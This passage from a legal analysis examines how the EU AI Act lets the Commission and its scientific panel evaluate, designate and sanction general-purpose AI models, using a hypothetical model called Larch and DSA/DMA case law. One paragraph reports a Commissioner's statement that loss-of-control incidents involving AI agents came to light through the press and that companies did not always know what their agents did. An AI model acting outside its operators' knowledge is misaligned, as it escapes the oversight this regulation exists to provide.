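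Article 92 lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model after consulting the Board. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means and can ask for the source code. It may appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do the testing. The Commission must set out the detailed arrangements, including how it selects these experts, in implementing acts.

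The Commission would be wise not to choose an evaluator from the three experts who wrote the Larch alert, even though they have already tested the model, because Larch's provider could complain that one of its accusers was checking the accusation. The Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to check whether appointing an expert as evaluator could compromise their impartiality in a task the panel has already assigned to them and, if so, to give that task to another member. This rule protects the panel's work rather than the evaluation.

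Under Article 93, the Commission can request three kinds of action where necessary and appropriate, and it can fine providers that do not comply.

- It can tell the provider to take measures to comply with Article 53 or Article 54, which concerns authorised representatives in the EU.
- It can ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level.
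- It can tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that offer binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

### Investigating a model outside the upper tier

No notification or decision has yet placed Larch in the upper tier, and the Act is unclear about how far the Commission can investigate such a model. Article 90(2) allows the Commission, after an alert, to use "the powers laid down in this Section" to assess the matter, which can be whether a model belongs in the upper tier. But Article 92(1)(b) allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks only in "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

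Information requests are the easier case. Article 53 applies to every provider, and the technical documentation it requires includes the number of parameters, information about the training data and the compute used. The Commission can ask Larch's provider for this to check compliance, and would learn much of what it needs for the first three criteria of Annex XIII. It would have a weaker case for asking how many Europeans use Larch, because having many users does not breach any duty. If the company had released Larch under a free and open licence, it might not have had to write the documentation.

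A qualified alert may let the Commission request information for a purpose that is unavailable when it acts alone. A formal request has to state its purpose, and Article 90(2) appears to make "assessing the matter" a lawful one once the panel has issued an alert. The Commission could then ask about user numbers without suspecting an infringement.

For information requests, the Commission has the better argument. The provider might reply that Article 90(2) only refers to the other powers, which keep their own conditions, and that Article 91 is about compliance. On that reading, the Commission could often do little in response to an alert about a capable model below the threshold. According to recital 163 of the Act, alerts are meant to "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", including where the panel suspects that a model meets the criteria for a systemic-risk model.

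For evaluations, the provider's position is stronger. Article 92(1)(b) mentions risk alerts as a typical reason for an evaluation, so lawmakers had alerts in mind when they limited the provision to models with systemic risk. An evaluation is also more intrusive, since it can extend to source code. The recital does not settle the point, because an investigation can consist of information requests alone. A risk alert about Larch would not help the Commission either, because it would not change the model's status.

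The Commission could answer that a model's status does not depend on a decision. If Larch has high-impact capabilities, it already meets Article 51(1)(a) and is a systemic-risk model in law, so Article 92(1)(b) covers it. In practice this is circular, because the Commission may need the evaluation to show that it was entitled to carry it out. The compute presumption would solve this problem for an unnotified model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations, but not for Larch. Larch's reported total is 7 × 10^24, and even a true figure 30% higher, 9.1 × 10^24, would be below the threshold.

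Article 92(1)(a) is a narrower option. It lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models in either tier, but only to assess compliance with the Act and only if the information from the provider is insufficient. For example, if the documentation for Larch gave a compute total that did not fit its number of parameters and its training data, the Commission could justify an evaluation to check whether the documentation was accurate. It could not use this provision merely to find out how capable the model was.

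The Commission may be able to avoid the dispute. Larch is on sale, so the AI Office can buy access and run benchmarks without using Article 92. It would need its Article 92 powers to see the source code or a version without safety filters, but that access matters more for measuring how dangerous a model could be than for comparing its general capabilities with the frontier. The Office could collect the benchmark evidence first, ask the provider for the rest, and carry out a full evaluation under Article 92(1)(b) once the Commission had designated the model.

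This sequence could cause a harmful delay if the danger is urgent. Risk-reduction measures under Article 93 require an evaluation, so the Commission might be unable to demand them for Larch until it had designated the model. Its power to restrict or withdraw a model does not expressly depend on an evaluation, but it would still have to show that such a drastic step was necessary and appropriate.

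### Designation outside the alert procedure

Designation would be the obvious outcome of the Larch alert, but the list of measures in Article 19 of the Implementing Regulation does not include it. The list follows Article 90(2), which refers to the powers in its own section of the Act, on supervision and enforcement, whereas the power to designate is in Article 52, in the chapter on providers' duties. The Commission can still designate a model after an alert, because an implementing regulation cannot remove a power that the Act confers. artificialintelligenceact.eu also describes designation as a possible result of an alert.

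The omission has some strange effects. If the benchmark evidence about Larch is strong enough for the AI Office to recommend designation without further information, the Office has no reason to launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93, so Article 19(1) requires it to close the alert. The panel might see its alert closed without explanation on the same day the Office starts drafting the decision the panel wanted. The Office could avoid this by sending the provider a short information request, which would count as a measure.

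The two-week limit does not apply to designation either. If the Office sends one information request on day 106, it has met the Article 19 deadline, and the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide on Larch's classification. The Implementing Regulation does not specify when the Office should close an alert that has led to a measure. An alert could therefore stay open for a year while newer models overtook Larch and weakened the case for designating it on its capabilities.

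The panel also has a smaller formal role in a designation than in measures under Articles 91 to 93. The Secretariat has to appoint panel advisers for those measures, but not for a decision under Article 52. Article 90(2) does not require the AI Office to tell the Board about a designation either, since it covers only measures under Articles 91 to 94. The panel could still give a published opinion on Larch's classification.

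## What a provider can do before and after designation

A provider has almost no rights while the panel is preparing an alert, and gains more as the Commission gets closer to a binding decision. Larch's provider would have to time its arguments carefully, because some work only before designation, others only in court, and others only six months or more after designation.

### While the panel prepares an alert

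Article 90 doesn't require anyone to tell the provider about an alert or ask for its views. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU body takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. But an alert doesn't change the provider's duties, so the provider would struggle to show that this right applies at this stage.

Larch's provider might still learn of the alert by attending a thematic hearing as a stakeholder, or by inferring it from the first formal request for information, which has to state its purpose. It could also ask for the alert under the EU's rules on public access to documents, though the Commission may refuse if disclosure would undermine an investigation.

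If the panel has misjudged the compute used to train Larch, the provider could correct the figure in a day, which is a good argument for asking it earlier. But a warned provider could quietly change the model behind its API before the Commission tests it. The panel can get most of the benefit by asking the provider factual questions without mentioning an alert.

### Whether the provider can challenge the alert in court

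Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a company can ask the EU courts to annul an act of an EU institution, but only if the act has binding legal effects. In *IBM v Commission* (case 60/81, 1981), IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision to open a competition case and its statement of objections, the document that sets out the charges. The Court rejected the action as inadmissible because both were preparatory steps. IBM had to wait for a final decision and could then challenge flaws in the earlier steps.

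The same reasoning rules out an action against an alert even more clearly. Unlike a statement of objections, an alert comes from outside experts rather than the authority that will decide the case, and the Commission can close it without doing anything.

A 2026 case about Apple supports the same conclusion. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission designates the largest platform companies as "gatekeepers", with extra duties for particular services. SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA* (2026) explains that the Commission classified iMessage as a type of service the DMA covers but later decided not to designate Apple for it. The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled Apple's actions concerning iMessage inadmissible. Larch's provider would likewise have nothing to annul if the AI Office closed the alert, even if the press had reported it and customers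 had left. The provider could sue the EU for damages, but would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, such as a leak of its trade secrets.

Larch's provider would first have a realistic chance in court when it received a binding demand. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the "Procedural Regulation", sets rules for evaluating models and for proceedings that can end in a fine. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. A provider that ignores the decision risks a fine, so it should be able to challenge the decision in court. Larch's provider would have a strong objection, since the Commission's main power to evaluate models for systemic risk covers only those in the upper tier.

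### Rights during an investigation

A provider has no right to a structured dialogue but should accept one if the AI Office offers it. The provider can use the dialogue to explain its figures before the Commission takes a position and, if the model is already classified as posing systemic risk, to offer commitments that end the matter.

The Procedural Regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. During an evaluation, the Regulation lets the Commission request access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the servers that host the model. The Commission can also require as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are testing.

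The provider can object to an outside evaluator. The Commission has to consider whether the expert shares ownership or staff with any provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. These factors don't include having voted for an alert, but the provider could argue that an expert who voted for one about its model can't work objectively, and Article 68(2) of the Act requires objectivity. That argument would be difficult to win, because the Procedural Regulation provides for dismissing an expert over a provider's objection only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria.

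Confidentiality doesn't entitle a provider to withhold information, but Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it.

In proceedings that may end in a fine, the Commission can also require the provider to mark its secrets document by document, justify each claim and supply redacted copies. If the provider doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. When the Commission plans to disclose information that the provider claims is confidential, the provider has a week to object. Before disclosing it, the Commission must then adopt a reasoned decision and wait at least another week.

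### The right to a hearing before designation

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. Article 18, which legislation.gov.uk reproduces under the title *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), has three main requirements:

- the authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order;
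- it must communicate the measure without delay and tell the company what remedies it has and by when it must use them;
- it must first give the company at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

If an authority skips the hearing because of urgency, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

These rights clearly apply when the Commission orders a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but it is less clear that they apply to designation. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* places Article 94 in the section on supervision and enforcement, while the power to designate is in Article 52, in a different chapter. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces Recital 164 beside the article. That recital is about monitoring compliance and investigating infringements. Designation is neither, and a company can be designated without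 having done anything wrong.

The better reading of the wording seems to be that a provider facing designation after an alert has a right to be heard, though no court has ruled on this. Article 90(2) is limited to the powers "in this Section", but Article 94 has no such limit. It applies Article 18 to "the providers of the general-purpose AI model", subject only to more specific rights elsewhere in the Act, and Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order". Article 52 gives a provider in this position no specific right to a hearing, so it does not displace the general rule.

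If judges disagreed, the provider would rely instead on Article 41 of the Charter, which guarantees a hearing, access to the file and reasons for the decision. A designation would count as an adverse measure. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), the General Court held that rules requiring costly measures, major reorganisation or complex technical solutions interfere with the freedom to conduct a business. The duties of a systemic-risk provider fit that description.

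Without Article 94, the provider would mainly lose the fixed minimum of 10 working days to be heard and the notice of remedies. The Charter sets no minimum period, and the Procedural Regulation doesn't set one either, because its rules on written observations and access to the file cover only cases that may end in a fine. The Commission would be unwise to offer less than it did to Amazon. It sent Amazon its preliminary findings on 22 February 2023, received the company's observations 21 days later and designated its online store on 25 April.

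EU courts annul a decision for breach of the right to be heard only if the outcome might have been different had the authority heard the company. Larch's provider should therefore be ready to show exactly what it would have said, for example that the panel had tested Larch with tools that its rivals lacked.

### Reassessment after six months

Suppose the Commission hears Larch's provider and designates the model under Annex XIII on 1 March 2027. The provider can request a reassessment under Article 52(5) starting in early September. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation.

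Because the reasons for reassessment must be new, most complaints about the decision itself do not qualify. If the Commission misread a benchmark in February, the mistake already existed when it designated Larch, so the provider would have to challenge it in court. Reassessment suits a change in circumstances. By September, Larch may have fallen behind several stronger models or lost its business customers. The Commission would then apply the Annex XIII criteria again.

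The Commission must take a request for reassessment into account, but it need not reassess, and Article 52(5) sets no deadline for its answer. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. This second waiting period applies only after a reassessment, so a provider whose request the Commission turns down without reassessing could apparently try again at once if it had new reasons.

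A provider might be able to challenge a refusal, but it would need to show new facts. EU courts generally don't let a company that missed the deadline to sue get a new one by asking the authority to reconsider its decision and then challenging the reply.

### An action for annulment

A provider has two months from notification of the decision to challenge it in court, and the General Court's rules add ten days for distance. On the assumed dates, Larch's provider would have until 11 May 2027. It couldn't ask for reassessment until nearly four months later, so it would have to decide whether to sue before knowing how the Commission would respond to that request.

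The two remedies also depend on facts from different times. PwC's *General Court annuls decision designating Meta as gatekeeper as regards Marketplace* reports that, in a case Meta brought about its Facebook Marketplace service, the General Court judged the decision on the facts and law at the time it was made. A model that overtook Larch in June 2027 would therefore not help in a court challenge to a March decision, but it could be the main reason for a reassessment request.

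In court, the provider could argue that the Commission had no power to designate, broke a procedural rule, misapplied the Act or misused its powers. It could also challenge the Act itself, because Article 277 TFEU allows a company that challenges a decision to argue that the general rule behind it is unlawful. Amazon did this with the user threshold in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission objected that Amazon was really challenging the articles on the duties that follow designation. The General Court agreed to consider the plea because the designation applied the threshold and would have been annulled if the threshold had been unlawful.

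Larch's provider could use the same route to challenge Article 51 or Annex XIII, but the Amazon case shows how hard it would be to win. The judges agreed that the DSA interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business but dismissed the action, recognising that lawmakers have broad discretion over political, economic and social choices and complex assessments. The provider might have a stronger argument on legal certainty than Amazon could have made, since Annex XIII has no overall threshold and a company can't calculate in advance whether it will qualify.

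### Duties while the case continues

An action for annulment doesn't suspend the designation. Larch's provider would have to meet the obligations in Article 55 from the day of designation, however strong its case, and would still have to meet them while waiting for a reassessment.

A provider could ask the court to suspend its designation temporarily. It would need to show an arguable case, a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and a balance of interests in its favour. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, applied for a suspension after the Commission designated it as a gatekeeper, but the President of the General Court dismissed the application on 9 February 2024, as the General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) records.

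Amazon had more success at first. In September 2023, the President of the General Court suspended its duty to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements on its store. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice reversed this on 27 March 2024. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the new rules. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued General Court interim ruling in Amazon lawsuit against European Commission* lists the reversal as the last step before judgment.

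A systemic-risk provider would probably find it harder than Amazon to show irreparable harm. Its main new duties are to test its model and report to the Commission in confidence, while Amazon faced having to publish commercial information that it could never make secret again. Interim relief would be more plausible against an order to withdraw a model or disclose a trade secret.

### How closely judges would look

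No court has reviewed a designation under the AI Act, but several companies have challenged similar decisions under the DSA and the DMA. The DSA's extra duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets certain numerical thresholds, but the company can try to rebut the presumption.

| Company | Law | Result in the General Court | Months from designation to judgment |
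|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | DMA | Dismissed, July 2024 | 10 |
| Zalando | DSA | Dismissed, September 2025 | 28 |
| Amazon | DSA | Dismissed, November 2025 | 31 |
| Meta | DMA | Marketplace designation annulled, Messenger upheld, June 2026 | 33 |
| Apple | DMA | Dismissed for the App Store and iOS, July 2026 | 34 |

The DSA cases were mostly about the user threshold. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods and lets other sellers use its site. It argued that only some of its visitors should count. The judges held that the Commission could count them all because the company couldn't separate those who saw other sellers' offers from those who didn't, according to Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*. A model provider without good records of its business users could lose for the same reason when the Commission assesses reach. Larch's provider should be able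 to show how many European customers use Larch, even though the Annex counts those to whom the model is available.

ByteDance's case is closer to the AI Act because the company tried to rebut a presumption with evidence about its market position. Lawyers Week's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* reports that the General Court found some errors in the Commission's assessment, but that they did not affect the decision's lawfulness. The court also rejected the claim that the Commission had infringed ByteDance's rights of defence. A provider that finds one wrong benchmark score in a designation decision may therefore fail to overturn it unless the rest of the evidence depends on that score.

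Meta got the designation of Marketplace annulled because of flaws in the Commission's reasoning, but the judges left the designation of Messenger in place. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission had not adequately shown how changes to Marketplace affected its conclusion that businesses used the service to reach consumers. Similarly, if Larch's provider submits new test results or points out that a stronger model has just come out, the Commission has to explain in its decision why it still considers Larch equivalent to the frontier. The Commission has much less to answer if the provider never raises such arguments.

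Annex XIII gives judges more to examine than a count of users, but applying it takes technical judgement, and EU courts usually allow the Commission some discretion on technical questions. They check whether its facts are accurate and complete, whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether it considered everything the law requires, but they don't normally redo the assessment. Larch's provider would therefore be unlikely to win by arguing that one benchmark deserves more weight than another. It would have a much better chance if the Commission had skipped one of the seven criteria, ignored the company's evidence or chosen a reference model without explaining why.

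A court victory can also come late. *EU court partially sides with Meta* (Desmarais and Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission had withdrawn the Marketplace designation a year before the judgment. ByteDance got its judgment quickly only because the General Court agreed to an expedited procedure. A 30-month case would last longer than many AI models stay on the market. Winning could still matter, because annulment cancels a decision from the start, and a fine for breaching duties that came only from that decision would lose its basis.

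Some of these rulings may change on appeal. Zalando appealed in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Amazon said on the day it lost that it intended to appeal, according to Reuters' *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label* (2025).

ByteDance's appeal is further along. On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice on the case, proposed that it dismiss the appeal. Reuters' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports that judges follow such opinions in around four out of five cases. Biondi thought TikTok could be an important gateway for businesses even though its users also use other social networks. When assessing reach under Annex XIII, the Commission could similarly argue that a model can have a large impact on the market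 even if its customers also use competing models.

### Fines

Designation is not a penalty, and Larch's provider could not be in breach of the upper-tier duties before an Annex XIII decision. Once those duties apply, the Commission can fine the provider for breaking them, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to ignoring an information request. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The ceiling can be a large share of a small developer's turnover. If Larch's provider had a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the limit would be €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

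Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The Procedural Regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The provider can ask for the file only after it receives the findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted documents that its own staff may not see. This access would matter if the Commission had compared Larch with a competitor's confidential results.

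The provider has no right to see the scientific panel's internal documents or correspondence, so the discussions behind the Larch alert and the votes of individual members could stay secret. But the Commission must provide every document that its preliminary findings mention, with secrets redacted, so the provider should receive a version of the alert if the findings cite it. If they cite only the underlying benchmarks, the provider may never see the alert.

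The Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the Commission must have initial evidence of an infringement. Before designation, Larch's provider would have a good defence to such an order if it had met its basic duties, because a dangerous capability in a lower-tier model is not in itself an infringement.

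The Commission has five years from the conduct, or from its end if it continues, to impose a fine. An information request or even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, but the Commission must normally act within ten years in total, plus any time spent in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals risks paying more. Judges have less power over a designation, which they can annul but not replace.

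### A notified model and a designated model

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, so a provider that notifies one starts from a weaker position than Larch's provider.

| | Notified above the compute threshold | Designated under Annex XIII after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the case | The provider | The Commission |
| Main arguments | The model lacks high-impact capabilities, or exceptionally presents no systemic risk | The model is not general-purpose, is not equivalent to the leading models, or the evidence is wrong |
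| When to submit evidence | With the notification | When the Commission hears the provider |
| When the upper-tier duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission decides |
| Reassessment under Article 52(5) | No | After six months |

Biondi's opinion in the ByteDance case suggests how strict judges could be with a provider that notifies. The DMA, like the Commission's AI guidelines, requires arguments that "manifestly" call a presumption into question. The competition-law scholar Schrepel (2026) writes in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi would require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", and would accept no rebuttal evidence after the notification. Schrepel objects that this reverses the usual rules of competition law, where the authority has the burden of proof and companies can produce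 evidence later.

The Commission might want to apply the same cut-off under the AI Act, since Article 52(2) also requires the provider to present its arguments "with its notification". But a gatekeeper notifies figures about an existing business, whereas an AI developer often has to notify before training, when it can only forecast how its model will perform. Refusing the developer's test results a few months later would therefore be much harder to justify.

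A provider that notifies the Commission without arguing against the classification may have no decision to challenge, because its model is classified as systemic-risk automatically under the Act. It could still contest the classification later if the Commission demanded something from it or fined it. If the provider does make arguments and the Commission rejects them, it has two months from the rejection to bring an annulment action.

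The company that did not report its 8 million chip-hours would be worst off. If the Commission designated its model under Article 52(1), the company could not use the reassessment procedure. Its best defense would be training records showing that its chips ran slowly enough to keep its training compute under the threshold. Without such proof, it could be fined for failing to notify and for every upper-tier duty it had neglected since its model first qualified.

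## Whether alerts can check an inactive Commission

National authorities cannot supervise general-purpose models, so if the Commission leaves a model alone, no other regulator can step in. The alert power looks like a remedy for this. To work as a check on an inactive Commission, it needs five things to be true:

1. The panel can see models and dangers that the Commission has missed or would rather avoid.
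2. A majority of the panel will vote for an alert about them.
3. An alert forces the Commission to respond.
4. People outside the Commission find out how it responded.
5. Someone can contest a refusal.

How much this matters depends on why the Commission is inactive. If it is merely short of staff, it may act as soon as the panel shows it good evidence. If it has a reason not to act, such as fear of a trade dispute with the United States, it will probably act only if refusing would have consequences for it.

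### What the panel can see

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A panel of 60 part-time experts adds specialists but few working hours. One member is Marius Hobbhahn, whose benchmark test for high-impact capabilities featured in the discussion of Annex XIII. People who design such tests are likely to notice early when an open-weight model catches up with the frontier.

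Not everyone expected the panel to be so specialised. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) complained that member states had used their say over the Implementing Regulation to get national quotas, which reserved 48 of the 60 seats for EU and EFTA nationals. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had an expert on the most advanced models, and wanted people with direct experience of testing them. The quotas did not keep such people off the panel, but may have left fewer seats for them.

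Specialists can help less with information that companies keep to themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for the AI Act, admitted in November 2026 that the Commission had learned of some loss-of-control incidents from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Panel members can read the same press reports, but they cannot demand a provider's documents without the Commission, and the Office keeps submissions to its complaint and whistleblower tools confidential.

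The Commission has other outside help. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* reports that the Commission has hired METR and EquiStamp, which test AI models, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, to support its work on loss of control. These contractors may see as much as the panel does, but they work on tasks the Commission has chosen and cannot issue an alert if it ignores their findings.

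Someone can tell whether the Commission is avoiding a case only if they know what it is already doing. The panel has an advantage because the AI Office briefed members on its enforcement actions at their November meeting. A member who hears nothing about a model that obviously deserves attention can ask why. The first premise therefore holds fairly well for capabilities outsiders can test, but poorly for anything that happens inside a company.

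### Thirty-one members whom the Commission appointed

The Commission selects the panel's members, appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation, and decides whether to renew members' terms. Its Implementing Regulation sets no criteria for renewal. The current members' two-year terms end in mid-2028, and a member who wants to stay might hesitate to embarrass the Commission.

The Commission cannot dismiss a panel member over a vote. It may end the membership of someone who resigns, breaks confidentiality or no longer meets the independence rules, and the AI Office may dismiss a member who breaches those rules. But the Commission needs no such ground to decline to renew a term. A non-renewable eight-year term, like those of the European Central Bank's executive board, would remove the pressure on members to vote with renewal in mind.

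The pressure is easy to overstate. Most members have university posts and do not depend on the panel for a living. They get no pay for work on an alert they start themselves, so they have little money to lose by starting one. Some, such as Yoshua Bengio, have warned publicly for years about losing control of AI, and the Commission still appointed them.

The Brussels Times reports in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* that by the end of July the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The European Commission's list of panel members, last updated on 5 November, still included him. The list may be out of date, but if it is correct, an adviser to the Office is also one of the 60 people who decide whether to send it an alert. The independence rule would not clearly prevent this, because it concerns links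 with providers, not with the Commission.

Low turnout is probably a bigger obstacle than loyalty, because abstentions count against an alert. An alert needs 31 votes, which is 52% of those voting if all 60 members take part, 62% if ten abstain and 78% if 20 do. Because members specialise in different fields, some will often feel unqualified to judge, as when a lawyer is asked to vote on a biology benchmark.

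The second premise is therefore plausible when the danger is striking and most members can assess it from a short paper, but much weaker in a technical dispute about whether a model like Larch is close enough to the frontier.

### A decision without an answer

An alert, unlike an ordinary letter from an academic, requires the Office to decide, normally within two weeks, whether to launch a measure.

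The duty is weak, though, because the Office can close the alert without giving reasons, or send one information request and then do nothing more.

The alert may matter more as a record than as a trigger for designation. It puts a dated, reasoned warning in the Commission's files, backed by at least 31 experts the Commission chose. If the model later helped someone shut down a hospital network, investigators would ask what officials did with that warning. A sensible official will consider this before closing the alert, but will worry much less about embarrassment if they expect nobody outside to learn of the alert.

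### Who would find out

Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation does not list alerts among the documents that the Secretariat must publish. Even if an alert counts as one of the "opinions" on that list, the Secretariat may withhold it where publication would disclose "strategic interests of the Union". During a trade dispute, the Commission could interpret that exception broadly.

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, both part of the Commission, run the panel's Secretariat. The Commission therefore controls the website on which an alert revealing its own inaction would appear. So far, most of what the public knows about the panel's work comes from Commission web pages and journalists.

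Member states may not hear of a closed alert either. The Office must tell the Board when it launches measures or refuses a document request, but not when it closes an alert. So national governments might never learn that 31 members had issued an alert, even though they would be told if the Office refused a request from 20 members for a training log.

Panel members could publicise an alert themselves, but they can lose their seats for breaching confidentiality. The Implementing Regulation does not make clear whether the existence of an alert is confidential, so a cautious member would stay quiet. Members can still publish their own research. Those who tested Larch could write a paper showing that it matches the leading models, without mentioning the panel's vote on it.

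Outsiders can ask about alerts in two ways. Any EU citizen or resident can request an alert under the rules on access to documents and challenge a refusal in court, but the court would rule on whether the alert can be kept secret, not on whether the Commission should have acted. The simpler way is for an MEP to ask a parliamentary question, which the Commission has to answer. When the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked about staff working on advanced models, Virkkunen replied with numbers, as Agence Europe reported in June. Another MEP could ask how many alerts the panel has sent and how many the Office has closed, since those counts would reveal no trade secrets.

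Because of these gaps, the lack of any public record of an alert does not prove that the panel has never issued one.

### Suing the Commission for doing nothing

Under Article 265 TFEU, a member state or another EU institution can ask the Court of Justice to declare that the Commission unlawfully failed to act. The applicant must first call on the Commission to act. The Commission then has two months to define its position, and if it doesn't, the applicant has two more months to sue. Individuals and companies can use Article 265 only if the Commission failed to adopt an act addressed to them, or one that would concern them directly and individually.

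The remedy works when the law imposes a clear duty. EU legislation required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the General Court ruled against the Commission in *Sweden v Commission* (case T-521/14, 2015).

Suing the Commission for failing to act works badly when the law leaves it a choice. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (case 247/87, 1989), a Belgian banana trader asked the Commission to bring proceedings against France over its banana market, and sued the Commission when it did not. The Court of Justice declared the action inadmissible because the Commission had discretion, and individuals therefore had no right to demand that it take a particular position.

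*Star Fruit* concerned proceedings against a member state, not supervision of a company, so it does not decide the matter for AI models. But the AI Act's wording is similar. The Commission "may" use its investigative powers after an alert and "may" designate a model, so a court would have to interpret "may" as imposing a duty before it could require either step.

The Implementing Regulation does contain one clear duty, to decide on each alert. Suppose the Office made no decision on the Larch alert by the deadline, day 106. A member state could call on the Commission to act the next day, but it could not sue until about day 168. If the Office closed the alert on day 167, the Commission would have defined its position and the member state could no longer sue for failure to act. Article 265 could therefore force the Office only to make a decision, which could be to close the alert.

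### Challenging a closed alert

Anyone challenging the Office's closure of an alert would need to bring an action for annulment under Article 263 TFEU. They would face the same obstacle as providers, because a closure has no binding legal effects. After a closure, the panel can still send another alert, and the Commission can designate the model.

A member state has the best chance of overcoming this obstacle. It does not have to show that the matter affects it, and it could formally ask the Commission to designate Larch and then challenge a refusal. EU courts judge a refusal by the nature of the act requested, and a designation is clearly binding. The judges would still allow the Commission wide discretion, so the state would have to show something like a manifest error, or that the Commission had ignored the evidence entirely. It would also have to know about the evidence, and the silence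 about closed alerts makes that harder.

The European Parliament has the same standing and has used it to put pressure on the Commission. In October 2021 it sued the Commission for not applying a regulation that lets the EU withhold money from countries that breach the rule of law. It dropped the case in 2022, after the Commission started proceedings against Hungary. The Parliament got much of what it wanted without a court ruling on the Commission's inaction. This suggests that a lawsuit can be useful even where the law is doubtful, if a political majority cares enough to bring it.

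The panel itself almost certainly cannot sue, because it is not an EU institution and the Commission regulation that set it up gave it no legal personality. It has a weaker case for an exception than the Parliament had in a 1990 case about radioactive food after Chernobyl. There the Court of Justice let the Parliament sue to protect its prerogatives, although the Treaty did not then provide for it. The Parliament's role comes from the treaties, and it had no other adequate way to defend that role, while the panel exists to advise and support the Commission. The 31 members who voted for an alert would do no better suing as individuals, because the right to issue it belongs to the panel.

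A rival of Larch's provider is in much the same position as the banana trader. It may resent paying for the testing required by Article 55 when Larch's provider does not, but designating Larch would not change the rival's own rights or duties, so courts would probably find that the decision does not concern it directly. A company that builds on Larch is in a slightly better position if it has filed a formal complaint, since the Act gives it a right to complain, but the Act does not expressly entitle it to a reasoned reply.

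Two other duties in the Act would make better targets for a legal challenge than a closed alert. The Commission "shall" ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Neither duty has a deadline, so a court would have to decide how long is too long, but it is still easier to prove that the list is missing than that the Commission judged one model unreasonably.

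### The Ombudsman

Standing is much less of a problem before the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in a member state, can complain, whether or not the matter affects them. The Ombudsman can also open an inquiry without a complaint and can inspect Commission files that the public cannot see.

The duty to give reasons in Article 41 of the Charter would be a natural basis for a complaint to the Ombudsman. A charity could argue that closing an alert without explanation is bad administration even if the Implementing Regulation allows it. The Ombudsman could look at the alert, ask the Office why it was closed and recommend a proper reply.

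The Ombudsman's recommendation would not bind the Commission. The Ombudsman would also probably not decide whether Larch equals the leading models, because that is a technical judgement. Inquiries take months, which is slow for a dispute about one fast-moving model, but an inquiry could do some good if the Office habitually closed alerts in silence.

The last premise therefore fails in the sense that matters most to the panel. Its members cannot challenge a refusal in court, and those who can may never learn of it. The one body open to everyone can only make recommendations.

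### "Act or explain" in financial supervision

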